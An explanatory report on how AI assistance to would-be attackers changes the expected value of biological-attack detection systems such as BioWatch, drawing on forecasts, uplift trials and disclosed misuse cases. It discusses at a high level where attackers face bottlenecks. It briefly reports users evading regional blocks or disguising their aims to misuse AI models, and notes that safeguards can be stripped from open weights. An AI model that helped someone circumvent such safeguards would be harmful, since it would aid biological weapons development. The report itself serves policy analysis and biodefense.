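# How AI-assisted bioweapons change the value of detecting biological attacks

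## Detection systems and how their value is calculated

A biological attack is the deliberate release of a bacterium, virus or toxin to make people ill. It can go unnoticed for days because the agent is invisible and the first victims do not fall ill immediately. Governments therefore pay for detection systems (air sensors, laboratories and disease-reporting networks) meant to reveal an attack while doctors can still protect most of the people exposed. The best-known example is BioWatch, a US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) program that has sampled the air of large American cities since 2003.

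The value of a detection system is hard to estimate because large biological attacks are so rare. An insurer can use records of house fires to price a smoke alarm, but there is almost no comparable data on these attacks. A detection system may never encounter one in its lifetime, yet it costs money and produces false alarms every year. One approach is to calculate an expected value by multiplying the harm the system would prevent by the probability that it will get to prevent it, then comparing the result with the system's cost.

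Artificial intelligence can affect nearly every part of that calculation. Models that can explain laboratory methods and help plan experiments may give attackers *uplift*, an increase in their ability to do harm beyond what the internet and other sources already allow. That would raise the probability of an attack. AI may also change which attacks a system detects and how often it raises a false alarm. Estimating the size of these effects requires the full calculation and some understanding of how detection systems work.

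### Three kinds of system

An air sampler pumps air through a filter, which a worker then takes to a laboratory. A technician tests the material on the filter for the DNA of a short list of organisms and gets a yes or no for each. Air samplers are useful because a filter can hold evidence of a release before anybody feels ill. However, they cover only the places where they are installed, and the laboratory finds only the organisms it tests for.

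Surveillance of patients and symptoms starts later, with people who are already sick. It uses doctors' reports of certain diseases, laboratory results, the complaints that emergency departments record and sometimes medicine sales. It may produce a firm diagnosis in one patient or a statistical flag from *anomaly detection*, which identifies data that depart from a model's predictions for normal conditions. For example, visits for fever in one district may run well above the level predicted for the season. The delay is at least the incubation period plus the time people take to see a doctor, but the method covers everyone who seeks care and is useful every winter even if nobody attacks. The anthrax letters of 2001 came to light through patients. In that attack, 22 people fell ill and five died, according to *Biosurveillance* (2015), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

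*Metagenomic sequencing* means reading all the genetic material in a sample instead of testing for listed organisms. The sample may be sewage from a treatment plant, wastewater from an aircraft, or swabs from arriving travelers who volunteer. A sequencing machine reads the sample as millions of short stretches of genetic code, and software matches these against databases of known organisms. The result is a list of what was in the sample and in what proportions, along with any stretches that matched nothing or looked out of place. Sequencing is therefore the main route to *pathogen-agnostic detection*, which does not depend on knowing in advance which organism to look for. Wastewater sequencing suits infections that spread from person to person, because many people have to be shedding an organism before sewage holds enough of it to read. It would be of little use in the first days after the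 release of a single cloud of anthrax spores, because anthrax does not spread between people in that way.

### BioWatch

President George W. Bush announced the BioWatch network in January 2003, and by the end of that year samplers were running in more than 30 metropolitan areas, according to *The BioWatch System* (2011), a chapter of a National Academies expert committee's review. In the worst case DHS planners considered, an anthrax release over a large city would expose a few million people, and hundreds of thousands of them would develop a disease that needs intensive care. The planners projected that antibiotics given within three days of the release would prevent nearly all the deaths. BioWatch's value therefore depends on detecting a release early enough for people to get antibiotics within those three days.

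The network is still largely manual. DHS's *Fiscal Year 2026 BioWatch Grant Program* (2026) describes more than 600 sampling units in over 30 metropolitan areas, together covering about a third of the US population. Workers change the filters every day of the year. Collecting a filter takes up to four hours and the first laboratory screen takes about six, so a release just before the daily collection is detected about 10 hours later. A release just after the collection stays on the filter for another day and is detected after about 34 hours. A positive screen then needs two more hours of confirmatory testing, which accounts for the detection time of 12 to 36 hours that GAO gives for the system. A warning therefore comes 10 to 36 hours after a release, and in the slowest case half of the three days has passed before officials begin to decide what to do.

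When the laboratory confirms the genetic signature of a listed organism, officials may declare a BioWatch Actionable Result (BAR). The National Academies committee that reviewed BioWatch thought the name misleading, because a BAR establishes only that matching genetic material was on a filter. The organism may have been dead or may live naturally in the area, and people may not have inhaled it. DHS had reported that millions of assays had produced no false positives, which was correct in the sense that the DNA detected was always present. The committee counted a BAR as a false positive if no attack had taken place, and concluded that every BAR up to the time of its review had been one. DHS has since adjusted the system to reduce such alarms, and no authority has announced an airborne attack on a BioWatch city, so the later BARs were presumably false positives too.

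BioWatch cost nearly $87 million in fiscal year 2015, or less than a dollar for each person in the cities it covers. DHS officials said the system could detect catastrophic attacks, which they defined as attacks large enough to cause 10,000 casualties, but they had never specified how well the equipment had to perform to do so. Because testers could not release live anthrax in a city, they used sealed chambers and harmless stand-ins, and the computer models DHS cited did not incorporate the test results. Twelve years after the first samplers were installed, GAO concluded that DHS lacked reliable information on the system's ability to detect an attack.

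The 2026 grant notice does not close this gap. It lists performance measures for local operators, such as the percentage of time that samplers are working, the percentage of filters that staff collect and the percentage that reach the laboratory on schedule. These are sensible for supervising a contractor, but they do not measure how many attacks the network would miss.

DHS has tried three times to replace the equipment and has not yet succeeded. It planned an interim automated system for indoor use, called Generation 2.5, and then canceled it. Generation 3 would have done the laboratory analysis in a box beside the pump and cut the delay to under six hours. DHS canceled it in April 2014, after trouble in testing and an analysis that it read as showing too little advantage for the price. The third effort was called Biodefense in the 21st Century, or BD21. In May 2021 GAO recommended that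 DHS follow best practices in judging whether the technology for a biodetection effort was ready, and DHS agreed. Defense Daily's *DHS Puts BioWatch Replacement Program on Hold* reported that the department had paused BD21 until it could assess the program's capabilities. The filters that workers collect today still derive from the 2003 design.

The DHS appropriations act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on April 30, 2026, broke up the Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office, which had housed BioWatch, and spread its work across the department. The July grant notice places BioWatch in the Office of Resilience at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) lists $84 million for a "Biological Support Program" among the transfers to FEMA. The line does not name BioWatch, but its size and destination make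 it very likely that this is most of BioWatch's current budget.

Part of the money reaches cities as grants. The July notice offered $35 million for up to 40 agreements with state and local agencies, to pay for collecting filters and, in some places, analyzing them. That figure excludes the central office and its national contracts, so it is not the program's total cost. An earlier $10 million competition, DHS's *Homeland Security BioWatch Program* (2026), closed in May. The program's location may also change. The administration's fiscal 2027 budget request, which predates the April act, would move the old office's programs into the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. AFCEA, a defense and electronics association, reports that the request includes funds for BioWatch.

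### Sensitivity, false alarms and response

People disagreed about whether BioWatch had ever produced a false positive because they used the term at two different levels, and most detection terms can cause the same confusion.

*Sensitivity* is the probability that a test comes back positive when the organism is present above a stated concentration. *Specificity* is the probability that the test comes back negative when the organism is absent. A system that tests continuously needs extremely high specificity, because the number of false positives per year is (1 − specificity) multiplied by the number of tests. If a laboratory tested 600 filters a day, or 219,000 a year, a specificity of 99.999% would still produce about two false positives a year for each organism on its list. There is also a trade-off between sensitivity and specificity, because a laboratory that accepts fainter signals will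 miss fewer real releases but report more false positives.

From here on, a *false alarm* is any alarm that an attack did not cause, even if the target organism was really present. Even a laboratory that makes no errors can therefore produce false alarms regularly, as BioWatch did. The *predictive value* of an alarm is the probability that an attack caused it. This depends on how common attacks are as well as on the quality of the test, and it can be very low when attacks are rare. The section on what an alarm means shows the calculation.

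Sensitivity also differs from the *share caught*, the fraction of attacks that a system would detect early enough to help. A system catches an attack only if the attacker uses a listed organism in a place with samplers, the wind carries enough of it to one of them, and the laboratory finds it in time. A system whose test has 99% sensitivity might therefore catch only one attack in five. The National Academies committee pointed out that no finite array of samplers, even perfect ones, could detect every conceivable release.

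Detection saves lives only when there is *response capacity*, which means the staff, drugs, vaccines, protective equipment and plans that turn a warning into fewer deaths. After a BAR, officials have to gather other evidence and decide whether an attack has happened, and the committee found no simple algorithm to guide them. A mass response is hard to reverse, and a mistaken one could greatly damage public trust. But if an alarm arrives in one day and officials hesitate for two, they lose all the time it gained them. GAO similarly judged the benefit of faster automated sensors uncertain because it depended on assumptions about response speed, which DHS largely does not control.

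### The net-value formula

These pieces combine into a single line, in which *V* is the net value of a system per year:

**V = p × s × B − C − F × k**

The *probability of attack*, *p*, is the chance per year of an attack of the kind being counted, before any alarm has sounded (statisticians call this the prior). Multiplying it by the share caught, *s*, gives the chance that an attack occurs in a given year and the system catches it. The *loss averted*, *B*, is the monetary value of the harm prevented by catching one attack early, given the existing response. Multiplying *p*, *s* and *B* gives the expected benefit.

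*B* is easy to overstate because it covers only the difference that the early warning makes. It excludes victims who would die even with the warning, and those whom doctors would save without it, once the first patients reached a hospital and someone made the diagnosis. A city with excellent patient surveillance therefore gets less from an air sampler than a city with none, provided that its hospitals would recognize the attack in time to treat people.

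The system's yearly costs are *C*, the cost of running it, plus the number of false alarms, *F*, times the average cost of each, *k*. For an alarm that officials investigate and dismiss, the cost is mostly staff time, extra sampling and laboratory work. A false alarm that led a city to give antibiotics to a million healthy people would cost far more. Because *k* is an average, even a small chance of such an error can account for most of it.

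The terms on the benefit side must all refer to the same kind of attack. Including every incident on the scale of the 2001 letters increases *p*, but a rooftop sampler has almost no chance of detecting a contaminated envelope, so *s* for such attacks is close to zero. The loss is also thousands of times smaller than in the planners' anthrax scenario. Combining *p* from small attacks with *B* from catastrophic ones would produce a large but meaningless number.

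The formula leaves out several possible benefits. A detection system might deter attackers or help investigators after an attack. The exercises that DHS runs with cities may improve how they handle other emergencies, and a sequencing program that finds natural outbreaks is useful every year, even without an attack. An analyst can add these as a separate benefit or subtract their value from *C*. The formula also treats a small chance of an enormous loss as equal to a certain small loss with the same expected value, but a government may reasonably prefer to pay extra to avoid the enormous loss.

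Often the most useful thing to do with the formula is to turn it around. The hardest term to know is *p*, so instead of guessing it one can ask how high it would have to be. Setting *V* to zero means that the expected benefit, *p × s × B*, equals the total cost, *C + F × k*. Dividing both sides by *s × B* gives the *break-even probability*:

**break-even p = (C + F × k) / (s × B)**

The system is worth its cost on average if the true probability is above this level; otherwise, the money would do more good elsewhere. Published cost studies include similar estimates for real programs, which a later section compares.

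### The example system

A hypothetical detection system with invented figures illustrates the calculation here and provides a basis for comparison in later sections. Its yearly cost is of the same order as BioWatch's, but the other figures are round numbers chosen for convenience, and none is an estimate of a real system's performance.

| Term | Meaning | Example system |
|---|---|---|
| *C* | yearly cost | $100 million |
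| *s* | share of attacks caught | 0.2 |
| *B* | loss averted per attack caught | $50 billion |
| *F* | false alarms per year | 10 |
| *k* | cost of each false alarm | $1 million |

The figure for *B* is based on an attack that would kill 100,000 people. The example values each death at $10 million, roughly what US regulators use when they weigh the cost of a safety rule. The reasoning is that if 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, 100,000 deaths are a loss of $1 trillion. The example assumes that early warning averts 5% of this loss, or $50 billion, which corresponds to 5,000 lives. That share is much smaller than in the DHS scenario, where prompt antibiotics prevent nearly all the deaths, and it allows for slow decisions, slow distribution and patients whom doctors would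 have diagnosed and treated anyway.

If the probability of such an attack is 0.3% a year (about one every 330 years), the expected benefit is 0.003 × 0.2 × $50 billion, or $30 million a year. Running the system costs $100 million a year and ten false alarms add $10 million, so the expected net loss is $80 million a year.

The example system breaks even if the annual probability of an attack is $110 million / (0.2 × $50 billion) = 1.1%, or one attack every 91 years on average. It is worth keeping at an estimated probability of 2% but not at 0.3%, and no past attack shows which estimate is right.

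The break-even probability depends as much on the response to a warning as on the sensors. If the city's plans for distributing drugs are poor and early warning averts only half as much harm, *B* falls to $25 billion and the break-even probability doubles to 2.2%. If nobody acts differently after a warning, *B* is zero and the system is not worth its cost at any probability of attack.

A detection system's record of catching attacks reveals little about whether it is worth its cost, even after decades. The example system just pays for itself when the annual probability of an attack is exactly 1.1%. At that probability, its chance of catching an attack in any one year is 1.1% × 0.2, or 0.22%, which adds up to about 6% over thirty years. It therefore has a 94% chance of running for thirty years without catching an attack, while producing about 300 false alarms. BioWatch has gone 23 years without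 a known catch, which is about what one would expect whether or not it is a good investment.

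## How AI changes the estimated probability of an attack

Past attacks are too few to give a usable figure for *p*, so analysts build one from parts that they can study separately. In its simplest form the calculation is:

**attacks per year = people who try × share able to make the agent × chance that the attack works**

Suppose that ten people a year set out to start an epidemic, that 1% of them can make a suitable virus, and that one release in five takes hold. The expected number of attacks is 10 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.02 a year. Because this number is so small, it nearly equals the probability of at least one attack, so *p* is about 2%.

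AI mainly affects the middle factor. A *large language model* (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can explain a procedure to a novice, suggest why an attempt failed and help plan equipment purchases. It could also increase the number of people who try, because more people attempt a project that looks feasible. It has less influence on whether a released virus spreads, unless it helps someone design a more dangerous one. Because the factors multiply, an AI system that doubled both the number who try and the share who are able would quadruple *p*.

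### Righetti's model

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, worked through this calculation in detail for GovAI, an AI governance research organization. The calculation covers only events in which one person, or a group of up to five acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization, builds and releases a virus, and the epidemic kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Righetti divides potential attackers by education and gives each category its own figures. The table shows the central estimates, with an arrow where a figure changes in a scenario with AI assistance.

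| | Laboratory biology PhDs | People with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make a virus in a working laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Share of those who would overcome the practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Share who would try in a given year | 0.3 per million | 0.03 → 0.06 per million | 0.01 → 0.02 per million |
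| Chance of a release per year (product of the rows above) | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.03% → 1.0% |

The practical obstacles include obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and avoiding police attention. Across the three groups, the chance of a release is about 0.8% a year at baseline and 5.6% with AI. Righetti then estimates a 20% chance that a released virus would kill 10,000 people, because even specialists cannot be sure in advance which viruses would spread. The chance of a release that kills 10,000 people is therefore about 0.15% a year at baseline and 1.1% with AI. Righetti also ran the model many times with a range of values for each input and obtained medians of 0.15% and about 1.0%.

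Righetti defined two testable conditions for the AI scenario. First, a controlled experiment would have to find that AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to build a virus as complex as influenza within three months. Second, a panel of judges would have to give an average score of seven out of nine to attack plans that graduates drew up with AI in two weeks. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

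Biology PhDs account for about three quarters of the releases at baseline but only a fifth in the AI scenario. Most of the added risk comes from people with a first degree in science, a far larger group, very few of whom could do the work today. Righetti also assumes that better odds of success would double the share of graduates and others who would try. Without that assumption, the probability of an epidemic would rise to about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

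The share who would try is also the input with the least evidence. A search of past cases found about two people with science degrees in 30 years who might have pursued an epidemic virus if they could have made one, which implies roughly 0.01 attempts per million people per year. A comparison with plots to assassinate US presidents gave a figure ten times higher, and Righetti's estimate for graduates lies between the two. Public records probably miss many plots. They include about eight ricin incidents in the United States this century, but some specialists Righetti consulted believed that more than ten people a year there intend to use the poison.

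Attackers' tendency to give up limits how much AI can raise *p*. Righetti estimates that 32% of those who put in at least a month of work would continue for three months, and 8% for a year. Forecasts that Righetti drew on imply that about 85% of successes by science graduates would come from people who keep going for six months or more. An AI system that let novices succeed after a year of effort would add few attackers, because most would have given up by then. To raise *p* substantially, it would have to let them succeed within three to six months.

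Righetti's median estimate of expected deaths rises from 2,000 a year to 14,000 with AI. The additional 12,000 deaths amount to about $100 billion a year if each is valued at $8.75 million. The 90% intervals for the probability of an attack are very wide, running from 0.02% to 1.4% at baseline and from 0.15% to 13% with AI, so the top of the baseline range is higher than the central estimate with AI.

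Six subject specialists and five *superforecasters*, people with unusually good forecasting records, reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were somewhat lower, rising from 0.1% to 0.6%, or from 2,000 to 8,000 expected deaths a year. The specialists agreed with Righetti on how many people could build a virus today but expected AI to add fewer. Their median for the AI scenario was 350,000 people, compared with Righetti's 981,000. All the reviewers had read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before they answered, so the similarity of the medians is weaker evidence than it would be if they had answered independently. Individual reviewers disagreed much more, and for some inputs their 90% ranges did not overlap.

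### The Forecasting Research Institute survey

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to directly estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Each participant then estimated how that chance would change if AI systems reached certain capabilities by early 2026.

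The median expert put the probability at 0.3%, or 1.5% if an AI system could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Several other capabilities raised the estimate by similar amounts, and the superforecasters gave similar answers to the experts.

AI systems reached that level within months of the survey. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had found that OpenAI's o3 model matched the top team. Most participants had not expected this until after 2030. Williams and colleagues thought AI had probably also reached another capability on their list, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

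Taken literally, the survey implies that the experts' estimate should now be 1.5%, but there are two reasons for caution. First, a forecaster who is told that AI will reach a level in early 2026 that seemed a decade away may conclude that all of AI is advancing faster than expected, and may raise the estimate mainly for that reason rather than because of the test. Second, the answers are hard to reconcile. The experts gave a slightly lower figure, 1.25%, for a world in which AI enables half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, which would be far more dangerous than a high score on a written test. The conditional forecasts support the view that capable AI would multiply the risk several times, but they are too rough to rank capabilities by how much risk they add.

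### The Active Site trial

A high score on a virology test shows that a model can give good advice to someone who asks the right question, but not whether a beginner can turn that advice into laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that tested this with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

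The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use LLMs and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The LLMs were the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory, using harmless materials for tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus. They received safety training but no technical instruction. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks.

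Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be chance, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could also have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

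The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. At growing cells, 69% of that group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and completing all three core tasks 1.3 times as likely (upper limit 2.35). The data are therefore consistent with AI slightly lowering the chance of success or doubling it. They are hard to reconcile with an elevenfold increase like the one Righetti's scenario assumes for science graduates, at least for novices using mid-2025 models.

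An attacker would face problems that the participants did not, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one project. But participants had only four hours of training in using LLMs and could work only during the sessions. Newer models were also likely to give better help, so Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

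### How forecasters responded to the trial

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The virologists' forecasts were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and the superforecasters' were the closest, at 8% and 16%.

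The forecasters also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Such a small revision after a surprising result suggests that most of them did not think the risk depended mainly on what novices could do in 2025.

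Parry and colleagues began their work in August 2025 or later, after o3 had matched the virologists, but their median forecaster's initial estimate was still 0.3%. This is a reason not to treat the earlier survey's 1.5% as the current expert estimate merely because AI has passed the test, though the comparison is loose because the participants and the exact question differed.

Parry and colleagues then asked about hypothetical repeats of the trial in 2026 with newer models. The median estimated probability of a large outbreak was 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the others succeeded, 1.3% if 50% of the AI group succeeded, and 0.3% if only 5% did.

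These three medians lie almost on a straight line. Each additional percentage point of novice success adds about 0.02 percentage points to the annual probability. With no novice success, the line gives a probability of about 0.2%, presumably from accidents and attackers who are already skilled. The line reaches the example system's break-even point of 1.1% when a little over 40% of novices succeed. Group medians need not reflect how any one forecaster thinks, but the pattern explains why a fivefold increase in novice success only about doubles the estimated risk.

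Most of the forecasters expected slow change. They predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030, which corresponds to about 0.4% on the line.

### Wrong advice and unpracticed hands

The reason the AI group did no better matters for predicting how much newer models will help. If the participants failed because laboratory work requires hands-on practice, better models will help only a little, but if they failed because the AI gave them bad advice, better models can fix that.

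*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined the chat transcripts and lab notebooks for one of the core tasks in a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, a policy research institute. Participants first chose components and a method, which they could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, so the hands-on work appeared to be the main obstacle.

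The notebooks, however, showed that many participants had requested several components, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones in the laboratory. In their final attempt, only 29 people had both the right components and a suitable method. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, a rate of 41%, which is about twice the rate based on the original count. If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at that rate, about 25 would have finished the task instead of 12.

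Rodriguez and colleagues found that the LLMs had often given incorrect advice about these choices. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written questions better, so they expect that trials with newer models could show a larger effect. Their 41% may be too high as a forecast for everyone, because the people who made the right choices may also have been more careful or capable. The figure also applies to only one of the three core tasks.

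Even on this account, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed to carry it out. Specialists call the missing skill *tacit knowledge*, which people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. Some experts Righetti interviewed said that new students need months to carry out such procedures, even under supervision. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single LLM, which makes sense if seeing a technique matters more than reading about it. The AI group also came to see the LLMs as less helpful over the eight weeks.

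*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. Drawing on the laboratory experience of SecureBio's scientists, it estimates that a person can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. The paper argues that the simplest paths to misuse need only the basic skills.

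The time needed to acquire skills and judgment matters because attackers in Righetti's model persist for only a limited time. Many determined attackers would keep going for the weeks it takes to learn the skills, but almost none would for the years it takes to develop the judgment. Judgment is also where good advice from an AI system could best substitute for experience. The trial therefore probably understates what a novice could do with a 2026 model. The new success rate cannot be calculated from the reanalysis, and measuring it would take another trial in a physical laboratory.

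### Newer tests of AI models

AI already has a large effect on work that people do entirely at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without LLMs on eight sets of biology tasks relevant to security. Those with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review. In at least one of the exercises, the organizers gave participants the key scientific paper, which probably narrowed the gap between the groups. The contrast with the Active Site trial suggests that AI has lowered the knowledge barrier much more than the physical one.

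The review also points out that people with some university training in biology may gain more than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Active Site excluded anyone with more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. Its results therefore provide little information about the people who contribute most of the baseline risk in Righetti's model.

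AI developers run their own evaluations before they release a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, using either an early version of Beam or Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The sample was small and included one significant outlier, and the exercise involved only one virus and no laboratory work. Such a trial could miss a moderate effect even more easily than Active Site's. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

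According to *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of Anthropic's assessment, the company appears to have concluded that Claude Mythos Preview, one of its strongest models, has probably crossed the threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic still considered the catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible" with filters and access controls in place. An evaluation of what a model can do is therefore only one input to *p*, which also depends on whether an attacker can get the model to do it.

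### Misuse cases disclosed in September 2026

Until recently, nearly all the evidence came from volunteers and hypothetical questions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds cases of real users whose activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the biological cases involved its most capable model families, Fable and Mythos.

*Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that five of the case studies were biological. They included work on bird flu, the virus family that includes smallpox, and toxins. The users had evaded regional blocks or disguised the purpose of their research. In one 30-day period, Anthropic identified about 35 research efforts that might be cause for concern.

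One case shows how hard such activity is to classify. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus to study changes that help it spread and evade immunity. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. A scientist might propose such work to prepare for natural outbreaks, but the results could also be useful to a weapons program.

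The users in the case studies were working scientists, and Anthropic said it could not be certain that any of them intended harm. But Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks, who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling" and described the activity as state-sponsored, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

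The 35 efforts should not be entered into the formula as 35 people who tried, because nobody has established how many were hostile, and Anthropic selected its published cases for being notable. The cases provide no evidence about novices, but they suggest that skilled researchers, perhaps backed by a government, are using AI for work that could support weapons. Righetti deliberately excluded such attackers from the model, so even a perfect estimate from it would be lower than the total probability of a biological attack.

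### Safeguards on AI and DNA synthesis

AI developers and companies that make DNA to order can both reduce *p*. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, add filters, and make these safeguards harder to circumvent, or *jailbreak*. DNA companies can check who their customers are and whether the sequences they order belong to dangerous organisms. This screening makes the practical obstacles harder to overcome, even for someone with the laboratory skills.

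In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, experts estimated a probability of 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if frontier models were also proprietary and protected against jailbreaking, and if the law required DNA companies to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures together would remove about nine tenths of the increase that the experts attributed to AI.

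This reduction matters as much to the value of a detection system as the original increase. Good safeguards make detection less valuable, so it is worth most if they fail. In the example system, *s × B* is $10 billion, so each 0.1 percentage point of *p* is worth $10 million a year. The system has an expected net gain of $15 million a year when *p* is 1.25% and an expected net loss of $70 million a year when *p* is 0.4%.

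The 0.4% forecast assumes that all those measures are in place. Requiring frontier models to be proprietary would rule out publishing their *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once a model's weights are public, anyone with suitable equipment can run it and remove its safeguards, and its developer cannot withdraw it. Righetti noted in 2025 that government guidelines on DNA screening were not legally binding and that some suppliers did not screen at all. The disclosed misuse cases add evidence that at least some users get around a developer's controls for a time before the developer stops them.

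### What the forecasts count

The forecasts so far concern similar but not identical events. The next table shows the results for the example system if each forecast's probability is used as *p* and every other term stays the same.

| Estimate | Event counted | Probability per year | Net value of the example system per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, baseline | Deliberate epidemic by lone actors, more than 10,000 deaths | 0.15% | −$95 million |
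| Righetti, AI scenario | Same | 1.05% | −$5 million |
| Williams and colleagues, baseline | Human-caused epidemic, more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | −$80 million |
| Williams and colleagues, AI matches top virologists on the test | Same | 1.5% | +$40 million |
| Parry and colleagues, after the trial | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.2% | −$90 million |
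| Parry and colleagues, if 25% of novices succeed with AI | Same | 0.7% | −$40 million |
| Parry and colleagues, if 50% of novices succeed with AI | Same | 1.3% | +$20 million |

The estimates that assume no additional AI capabilities are all well below break-even, while those that assume a large effect from AI fall on both sides of it. The estimates are not independent, because Righetti also worked on the 2025 survey and the Active Site trial, and used the survey's answers in the model. Individual forecasters also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. In the first round of Parry and colleagues' survey, a quarter of forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more, a 200-fold difference.

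Parry and colleagues count accidents, such as a virus escaping from a laboratory, as human-caused. A network that sequences wastewater could detect an epidemic whatever its origin, so its owner may reasonably include accidents when valuing it, provided that the estimated benefits include them too. But accidents are not attacks, so *p* should exclude them, and AI help for novices with harmful intentions would not make accidents more likely. If accidents account for half of a 0.3% forecast, *p* is 0.15%.

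The forecasts also cover the whole world, and the epidemics they describe would usually be much larger than the attack in the example. Righetti's average is 2.5 million deaths, 25 times as many as the example assumes. A planner who uses one of these probabilities for a real system would need to re-estimate *s* and *B* for an epidemic that might begin on another continent.

The mismatch is more serious for BioWatch, whose main planning case is an airborne release of anthrax. Righetti's estimate excludes such an attack by definition, and the large surveys asked about epidemics and outbreaks but did not ask separately about releases over a city. Righetti suggests that a mass anthrax attack would require industrial-scale production and is plausible only for groups with considerable resources. If so, AI help for novices would change BioWatch's *p* little. Help for trained scientists could change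 it more, but there is much less experimental evidence about that kind of help.

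## Which attacks the systems would catch, and how attackers might adapt

A higher probability of attack makes a detection system more valuable only if the system can catch some of the added attacks. Suppose that AI raises *p* from 0.3% to 1.3% a year. If the example system catches a fifth of the added attacks, the same share as of the others, its expected net result goes from a loss of $80 million a year to a gain of $20 million. If it catches none of them, the loss stays at $80 million. To break even, the system would have to catch 16% of the added attacks.

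### The chain from release to detection

*BioWatch and Enhanced National Biosurveillance Resources* (2011), a chapter of the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's review of BioWatch, lists ten conditions that must all be met for the network to save anyone. Somebody must release a large amount of an agent into the air, in a city with samplers, and the laboratory must test for that agent. The agent must still be able to infect people, enough of it must drift to a sampler, and the laboratory must detect it. Officials must then recognize the result as an attack, an effective treatment must exist, officials must decide to use it, and health workers must distribute it in time.

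The committee rated only one of these steps as likely, that the laboratory would detect an agent present on the filter, and it put a question mark after that rating. It called the other steps uncertain or dependent on circumstances. It had not received the official estimates for several of them, including the chance that an attack would occur in a BioWatch city, so no public estimate of BioWatch's *s* can rest on official figures for the whole chain.

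The table uses invented figures to show how quickly such a chain reduces the share of attacks caught. Each probability assumes that the conditions above it hold. The table leaves out whether the agent can still infect people, because the example counts only attacks that would kill 100,000 people, and those require an agent that can.

| Condition | Invented probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
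| The attack is a large airborne release | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| It takes place in a city with samplers | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| The organism is on the laboratory's list | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| Enough of it reaches a sampler | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| The laboratory finds it and reports it in time | 0.9 | 0.20 |

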